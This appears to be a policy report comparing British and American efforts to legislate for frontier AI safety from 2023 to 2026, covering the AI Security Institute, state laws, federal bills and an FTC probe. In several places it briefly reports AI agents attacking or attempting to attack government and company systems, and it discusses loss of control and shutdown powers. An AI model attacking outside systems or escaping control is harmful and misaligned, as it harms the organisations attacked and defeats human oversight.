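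The institute had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). They test models for dangerous abilities, including the hacking described above, and advise ministers on the results. The institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026).

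But the institute cannot make a company do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Under the voluntary arrangement, a company can decline to share a model before release, keep quiet about an incident, or release a model that it judges to be safer than the institute does. The last of these matters most for catastrophic risk, because a developer could release a model that the institute considered too dangerous.

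Even the institute's access to models is less secure than it looks. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks succeeded, and the institute was soon testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With a legal right to see the models, the institute would not have had to ask, although Britain might have struggled to enforce that right against an American company.

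### The pledge and the first delays

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, which set out its legislative programme, the new government said it intended to legislate on such models but listed no AI bill. The programme did include a cyber security bill, which became relevant two years later.

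Nine days after the speech, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the government remained committed to AI legislation and would "shortly" consult on its proposals. He had earlier said that Labour would replace the voluntary codes with a legal duty on AI companies to release their safety data. Fourteen months after the election, Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, collected these promises in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). There was still no bill and no consultation. She had asked for the date of the consultation in a written question, but the reply did not include one.

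According to the Guardian, ministers first planned a short bill that would make companies hand over their models to the institute for testing, and hoped to publish it before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the newspaper reported that they had put it off until at least the summer because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next parliamentary session, which meant 2026 at the earliest. This bill would have more opponents because it would also deal with copyright, on which AI developers and the creative industries were already fighting.

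Kyle predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms humans in every area, would arrive before the 2029 election, according to The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026). If he was right, Labour had one parliament in which to regulate it. The article quotes Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who argued that a government that really believed this would treat it as a national emergency. Kyle moved to another post in September 2025, and Liz Kendall took over the bill, which had still not been written.

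### The change of prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital policy went to the culture department. The Guardian reported on 18 September that the former department's draft plans for compulsory testing before release had lapsed.

Taking over between elections in 2026 saved the new prime minister some time, but less than might be expected. A bill already before Parliament can survive a change of prime minister, as the cyber security bill did, but a policy still being drafted inside a department depends on someone in the new government wanting it and on the officials who wrote it still working together.

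Burnham's reorganisation also raised AI's rank in government. Narayan, previously a junior minister, got a seat in Cabinet, and a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, who had been science minister under Starmer, reported directly to the prime minister. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports Burnham saying that others had to talk him into having a Cabinet minister for AI. His priorities on taking office were regional investment and moving power out of Westminster. Cavanaugh and Singer warned that week that Britain's success with AI would depend largely on choices made in his first few months.

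Events then pushed AI up the agenda. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. News organisations reported that AI agents made by American companies had carried out or attempted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes both, among other pressures. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

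### October 2026: new measures and a late clause

The government responded on 12 October with a set of measures, most of which needed no legislation. Two pilots had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and ministers extended the work across government. They began planning for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. They also promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help verify what AI developers say about their systems. Narayan told companies in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to stop them.

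The one legislative measure concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. The bill updates the security duties of essential services such as hospitals and energy and water companies. On 12 October Narayan said that ministers were considering how it could cover AI better, including the risk of losing control of a system. Ministers tabled an amendment a week later.

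According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it goes much further and would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests and punish those that refused. An AI developer could be covered by the law because a power company or data centre used its model, which would make the developer a critical supplier.

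Smith opposes the clause and describes its widest possible use. But if she is right about its text, the government had tabled much of what Labour promised in 2024, in a bill about something else. Her complaint about the timing is better justified. Ministers tabled the clause on 19 October for the last Lords stage at which peers can make substantial changes, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. Peers would have had one week to study a power over the world's largest AI companies. Such short deadlines are one disadvantage of adding a new policy to a bill already in Parliament.

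At the end of October the bill was close to the end of its passage. After that debate, it needs a third reading in the Lords, the Commons' agreement to the Lords' changes and royal assent. The clause also needs secondary legislation, which the government has promised to consult industry on first. If the bill became law around the new year and the regulations took nine months, they would take effect on the usual start date of 1 October 2027. Even if nothing goes wrong, that would be more than three years after the election.

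### The ten gaps

The most thorough account of what Britain still lacks came on 18 November from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the MPs who oversee the business department. The committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and listed ten gaps. Seven of its eleven members are Labour, including its chair, Liam Byrne, so the criticism came largely from the government's own side. The right-hand column below is a judgement of how far the October clause might fill each gap, based on Smith's and Telecompaper's accounts of the clause.

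| Gap | Could the October clause fill it? |
| --- | --- |
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | No |
| No legal right of access to models | Largely, for models that essential services use |
| No independent check of companies' safety claims | Partly, through inspection and testing |
| Too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models | Doubtful |
| No duty to produce evidence of safety before release | Partly, if ministers require tests early enough |
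| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Probably, for cyber incidents |
| No power to restrict or stop a model's use | Unclear |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No |
| Weak liability and redress | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

The fourth gap is the most worrying if the decisive step is AI that does AI research, because a company can use such a system for months without releasing it. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale would take effect too late. The eighth gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and no one can recall once copies have spread.

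The committee thought one Act would not be enough. It proposed targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. These requests are sensible, but together they would take a lot of parliamentary time. A government short of time would have to choose among them, and the legal right of access and the power to stop a model seem likely to matter most in an emergency.

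### Whether Britain can legislate alone

Burnham's view changed quickly. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI could "tip into a technology that creates significant harm", as Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A few days earlier a cyberattack had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He also read out part of a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

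The institute wrote that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this "highly uncertain". It also found no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports both statements. The government's own experts had now given the prime minister a clear warning in person, which set a new starting point for measuring how long the government takes to act.

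Burnham responded mainly by proposing international action. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a compact on AI by the summit he will host in Manchester that November. He set out principles for the compact, including human control and independent verification. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, presents the proposal as an urgent call for nations to act together. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit. But he did not promise a domestic law, and Khan notes that a few weeks earlier the government had refused to commit to an AI bill or an AI regulator.

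In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but also said that no single country could deal with these challenges. He pointed to capable models that developers distribute openly, which cross borders regardless of British law. Ministers have not said that Britain cannot legislate alone.

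This is correct about some goals and wrong about others. Britain cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model in California or Hangzhou, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent could move the work. But Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, as it does for medicines and cars, and the company can then comply or stay out of the British market. The October clause relies on this leverage over foreign companies, so the government evidently thinks acting alone can achieve something.

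Waiting for the G20 would also use up much of the time available. On the ordinary timetable of 13 to 38 months, a bill begun in December 2026 would produce an enforceable rule between January 2028 and early 2030. If work started only after the summit, the rule would come between December 2028 and early 2031, possibly after the next election, which must take place by August 2029. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before either range begins.

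### The case for waiting

Narayan's weakest argument for not introducing a bill was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. At Labour's autumn conference, the minister said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

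John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and copyright owners generally have to sue to enforce their rights. A developer can also buy licences or train its model abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not stop a model trained elsewhere from attacking a British hospital.

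Narayan had a better argument about expertise. In his October speech he recalled the early laws against child labour in factories, which achieved little because the state could not enforce them. It did not create an inspectorate until 1833, and then had four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that institutions matter as much as laws. The AI Security Institute supports this, since a testing law would have been useless in 2024 without people able to do the tests. But the factory example also supports the case for legislation, because an Act of Parliament gave the inspectors their powers, including the right to enter a mill, while the institute's staff have the expertise but no right of entry.

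Another reason, which ministers have stated less openly, is that Britain relies on American and Chinese models and would suffer if companies withheld them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. In the EU, which has an AI law, the figure was 11 per cent. Smith blames regulation for the British delays, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain most of its 7 per cent. If the AI Act accounted for the whole difference between Britain and the EU, which is unlikely, a comparable law would affect about one more release in 25. This would harm hospitals and businesses, and also cyber defence, where a late model leaves systems open to attackers who already have it. The harm seems small compared with the risks that the law was meant to reduce.

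The Collingridge dilemma also applies here, because a bill drafted in the autumn of 2024 might have concentrated on tests before public release and missed the use of AI inside the companies developing it, which worried MPs two years later. That is a reason to write a short, adaptable law, but it does not explain why the government gave up a short bill in favour of a comprehensive one.

### What caused the delay

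Procedure alone could have taken up much of the 29 months. The cyber security bill is a good comparison because ministers wanted to pass it and announced it in the King's Speech of July 2024. The UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) gave details in April 2025. The bill reached the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), and was still in the Lords eleven months later, 27 months after the speech. An AI bill moving at the same speed would probably not have been in force by December 2026.

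However, procedure cannot explain why the AI bill never even reached consultation. If ministers had introduced their short bill at Christmas 2024, as they first hoped, it would have taken effect between July 2025 and August 2026, given the usual time for a bill to pass and come into force. Parliament could have passed it faster, as it did the Coronavirus Act in 2020.

The bill was already 19 months behind the original plan when Burnham took office, so the change of prime minister cannot have caused most of the delay, though it did end work on the last known draft. The earlier switch from Kyle to Kendall probably added to the delay, although Narayan provided some continuity by holding the AI brief under both Starmer and Burnham.

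American pressure is harder to judge. The Guardian's sources described British ministers choosing to align with Trump, not Washington demanding that they drop the bill. The ministers may have expected a hostile reaction and acted before anyone threatened them. The negotiations over model access in the autumn of 2026 show that the US government had some influence over what the institute could test, and British ministers would have had that in mind when deciding whether to regulate American companies.

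Fear of losing investment is a better-supported explanation. By February 2026 the government had announced five "AI growth zones" with about £36 billion of private money for data centres, according to The Spectator. Starmer had made AI central to his plans for economic growth, and a dispute with the industry would have put those plans at risk. Nobody knows whether requiring companies to submit models for testing would have driven that money away. A data centre's location depends heavily on the price and supply of electricity, and Britain's electricity was already among the most expensive in Europe.

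The same government could act quickly on its main priorities. It published its plan for AI and growth in January 2025 and, according to an audit, had delivered 75 per cent of the proposals a year later. Much of that plan needed money and administrative decisions, which are easier than legislation, but the government never even opened a consultation on the AI law. Ministers also faced little pressure from voters or opponents. By early 2026, neither the Conservatives nor Reform UK had said much about AI.

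The events of October 2026 suggest that priorities were the main cause. Between the summer and the autumn, Parliament's procedures stayed the same, and Britain still depended on American models and wanted the investment. But ministers were paying more attention to AI after a prominent resignation and a series of attacks. The government had a clause before the House of Lords thirteen weeks after Burnham took office and one week after Narayan said he was considering the idea. The other fears probably explain why it was a clause in a cyber security bill rather than the law Labour had promised.

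## United States: the presidency, Congress and the states, 2023 to 2026

The United States has changed its AI policy faster than Britain since 2023, but often by cancelling earlier policy. President Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Congress has refused to stop the states from regulating AI and has passed no frontier AI law of its own. As of December 2026, the only American laws written specifically for the safety of frontier AI are therefore state laws. American policy matters more than Britain's because many of the leading developers are American and a US government can regulate them directly.

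### An order that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. An executive order instructs the federal government, and it can bind private companies only if a law already gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A company using more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security and the results of safety tests. That threshold was about five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the requirement applied mainly to future models.

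The order gave the department 90 days, and in late January 2024 the White House reported that the department had begun to demand the information. The response lag was about three months, compared with 13 to 38 months for an ordinary British law. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports, but had not finished it when the presidency changed hands.

The Republican platform for the 2024 election promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration and 448 days after Biden signed it. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* notes that his first administration had already told agencies in 2020 to avoid a precautionary approach to AI. Presidents can make and undo orders quickly because they need nobody else's consent. Britain's Labour Party, by contrast,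 promised a law and had not passed one after 29 months. Biden's order would probably have survived a Democratic victory, so the 2024 election decided whether developers still had to report.

Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, in early June 2026. Companies may give the government a model for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before its planned release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Because testing is voluntary, the federal government had less legal power over frontier developers in mid-2026 than in early 2024, although the models had become far more capable.

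The tests also lacked public standards, so outsiders could not tell what would make a model fail or whether the tests were strict enough. In August the White House gave a few companies an outline of how the reviews would work but did not publish the details. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that more than two dozen advocates from left and right asked for the details and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. Five Democratic senators also complained in an August letter about case-by-case regulation and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

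### Attempts to stop the states

While federal policy went back and forth, states began to write their own rules. AI companies dislike having to follow as many as fifty different sets of rules, and Republican leaders responded by proposing pre-emption, a national law that would override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

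The vote count overstates opposition to the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the result showed that Republicans could not unite behind the ban. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, calls pre-emption the party's biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states were writing their own rules and their governors defended those rules against the White House.

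Republicans in Congress tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and failed again. Outside a budget bill, they also had to overcome the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most legislation. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that this required seven Democratic votes and that Republicans would have to offer something in return.

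Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order defied the will of voters in states of both parties, from California to South Dakota. A president cannot repeal a state law, and California's main frontier AI law took effect on schedule three weeks later. The order may still have deterred other states from regulating AI, because a state has to pay to defend its law in court even if it wins.

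In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a framework for legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) describes it as a request for national rules that would override state laws and support the industry while keeping some safeguards. At a hearing covered in WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic representative from California, raised a common objection to such plans, saying Congress should not stop states from protecting people while passing nothing itself.

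The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, was meant to answer that objection by combining pre-emption with federal duties for developers. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

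### California and New York

The state laws show how quickly an American legislature can act. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the first major attempt, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut a model down completely. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

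Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The evidence so far is mostly against him, since the models that attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026 all came from large developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). His argument may become stronger as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power.

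Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. Frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down.

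New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, creates a state office to oversee them, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before she signed the bill.

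| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | February 2024 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Passed by legislature | August 2024 | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Governor's decision | vetoed September 2024 | signed September 2025 | signed December 2025 |
| Start date | would have been January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Introduction to effect | would have been 11 months | 12 months | 22 months |

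California has some advantages over Congress. One party controls both houses and the governor's office, a minority cannot filibuster, and most new laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. New York's legislature was also quick, taking only three of the 22 months before the law takes effect. Governor Hochul then took six months to negotiate and sign the bill, and the final text gave companies just over a year to prepare.

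In practice, both laws set a national minimum for disclosure, because few AI companies would give up customers in California or New York to avoid publishing a safety plan. But neither law lets an official keep a dangerous model off the market, and SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a developer whose model broke into another company's network might have nothing to report if nobody was hurt.

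California added outside checks on AI in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 (LaCasse). SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, so its veto delayed outside checks by about two years. Some forecasters now expect the whole transition to superhuman AI research to take about as long.

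### What Congress had enacted by late 2026

Congress has done much less. In August 2026, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of bills from the law firm Steptoe, showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Congress also writes instructions about military AI into its annual defence bills. Neither the Act nor these instructions place a safety duty on companies developing frontier models.

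Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to Duball (2026) in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

Congress went into the November election without passing AI safeguards, even though powerful senators were working on a bill. In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader. LaCasse cites people close to the talks who thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a safety law before November. But the House was about to leave Washington until after the election.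 CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some Democrats asked the Speaker to keep the House in session until it had passed AI safeguards.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the federal bills, grew out of the June draft. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, two from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. That threshold is far below the harm a severe pandemic would cause, which is sensible because the law is meant to work before the worst happens.

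A developer's duties depend on its size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The financial thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
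| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an annual audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Give an independent verification organisation access to its records and unredacted materials at any time |

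The verification organisations would be private bodies licensed by the government. If one found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on the basis of a new finding. A company that broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

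The power over internal use is the bill's greatest strength, and it would fill a gap like the one British MPs found in the UK's rules. The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt, so it would cover break-ins that SB 53 might miss.

The thresholds in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are a weakness because the official in charge can raise them but not lower them. If algorithms keep becoming about three times more efficient each year, in two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about a ninth of the computing power, and fall outside the law. The revenue test would also keep a laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing in the lowest category. It would not have to publish a safety framework or have an auditor, though the Secretary could still suspend its model.

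The standard for acceptable risk is also vague. Under it, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two people could apply that standard to the same model and reach opposite conclusions if one expects AI to cure most diseases and the other sees a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover.

The bill could be put into practice fairly quickly by federal standards. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write the main regulations, and large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which usually takes months. The emergency power requires a written finding rather than new regulations, so the Secretary could presumably use it much sooner. But the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's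 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

### Compulsory testing and a ban on superintelligence

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed a narrower bill, the Secure AI Act. At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and the software needed to run it. The bill covers models that perform well on tests of dangerous tasks, however much computing power went into them, and a board of experts would keep the tests up to date. The bill is therefore less likely than the FRONTIER Act to become outdated as algorithms improve.

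However, the NSA could not stop a release. King & Spalding note that the agency could only offer guidance, which the company could ignore, and that the company could release its model after 21 days even if the tests were unfinished. The minimum fine for refusing access is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford. The bill also applies only when a company puts a model on the market, so a model it kept for its own research would not be tested.

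Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, proposed a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and companies could face "the corporate death penalty" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*).

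Under most bills, companies carry on while officials write the rules, so delay increases the danger to the public. This bill's pause would make companies wait, which would give them a strong reason to help the new department finish. The definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and AI already exceeds most people at many tasks, so courts would have to decide how much more the phrase requires. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, but nobody has a reliable test for that ability.

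| | FRONTIER Act | Secure AI Act (Warner) | Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government access before release | Through verifiers, for very large developers | Yes, 21 days before | Yes, at every stage |
| Approval needed for release | No | No | Yes, for advanced systems |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time | No | Yes |
| Covers internal use | Yes | No | Yes |

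Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Steptoe also lists an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical means to shut a system down, and a bill that would let rivals agree to delay a dangerous model without breaking competition law. This last bill could help soonest, because it removes an obstacle and needs no new regulator.

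### The midterms and the chance of a law in 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI swayed few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the result will determine much of what happens to AI. Voters also passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, and Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. If that happened, it might slow AI more in 2027 than any law Congress could pass by then.

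Hashim predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. It would require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He argues that large majorities leave Democrats with less need to compromise, and that Republicans who have just lost badly may be more willing to defy Trump. He also cites the poor election results of political groups funded by the AI industry and the success of groups that favour safety rules. He expects AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. House Democrats have also discussed a select committee on AI that could compel witnesses to testify.

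He made his forecast the morning after the election, when he thought Democrats might reach 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. The later CBS News estimate was slightly lower. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need under each estimate if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Democratic seats | To end a filibuster | To override a veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54 in the Senate, 256 in the House | 6 senators | 13 senators and 34 representatives |
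| 56 in the Senate, 261 in the House | 4 senators | 11 senators and 29 representatives |

The filibuster looks manageable, since several Republicans have already sponsored AI safety bills. A veto is a much bigger obstacle. In Trump's first term, Congress overrode only one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light regulation, which he would welcome. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a law that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

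Trump might sign a federal AI bill only if it pre-empts state laws, and accepting that would be a bad trade if pre-emption took effect too early. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers over transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors say it targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. Large developers would have a year to meet the main federal duties. If pre-emption started on the day of signature, they could spend most of that year under weaker rules than they have now. Congress could easily avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

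Congress's attempt to regulate social media is a discouraging precedent for AI. The Kids Online Safety Act, first introduced in 2022, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger package but died in the House. In June 2026 the House advanced its own version, but Duball reports that it lacked the Senate's support, largely because it left out a legal duty of care for platforms. Both chambers wanted a law but could not agree on its text. AI legislation might fail for the same reason, since members who support "guardrails" may mean anything from published safety plans to a ban.

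There are reasons to expect action on AI to go better. OpenAI asked Congress in September to pass binding national safety requirements, and the leaders of Anthropic and xAI have also called for more government oversight. But companies may want a weaker law than the public does. Several leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

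The opportunity may also be short. Leicht argued in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best time to pass AI legislation would be right after the midterms, before the next primaries made cooperation harder. The presidential primaries are due in early 2028, little more than a year after the midterms. A law that requires testing and incident reports in return for some pre-emption of state laws seems more likely than the approval system Hashim predicts, because Trump would have the strongest reason to veto an approval system.

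Even on Hashim's timetable, a new law would come late by some forecasts. If Trump signed a bill with the FRONTIER Act's deadlines on 31 March 2027, the regulations would be due by 27 September and the main duties would begin by 31 March 2028, almost four and a half years after Biden's order. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027. At that point, only the emergency power would be certain to exist. A president taking office in January 2029 would still benefit, because the regulator would already be at work. Repealing the law would take an Act of Congress, though a hostile president could leave its powers unused.

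### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The government can use existing powers against AI companies without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation began that summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

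The FTC is relying on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that has been in force since 1938, so it could start within weeks or months of the summer's incidents, even under a president who had resisted new AI regulation. Companies must comply with its demands, whereas the government's tests under the June order are voluntary. State disclosure laws may help the FTC. If a company publishes a safety plan because SB 53 requires one and then doesn't follow it, the FTC can argue that the company deceived its customers.

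An unfairness case would be harder. The FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The victims of the test incidents were mostly outside organisations, and an AI that a company uses only internally may have no consumers. The FTC has no general power to require tests before release or to license models.

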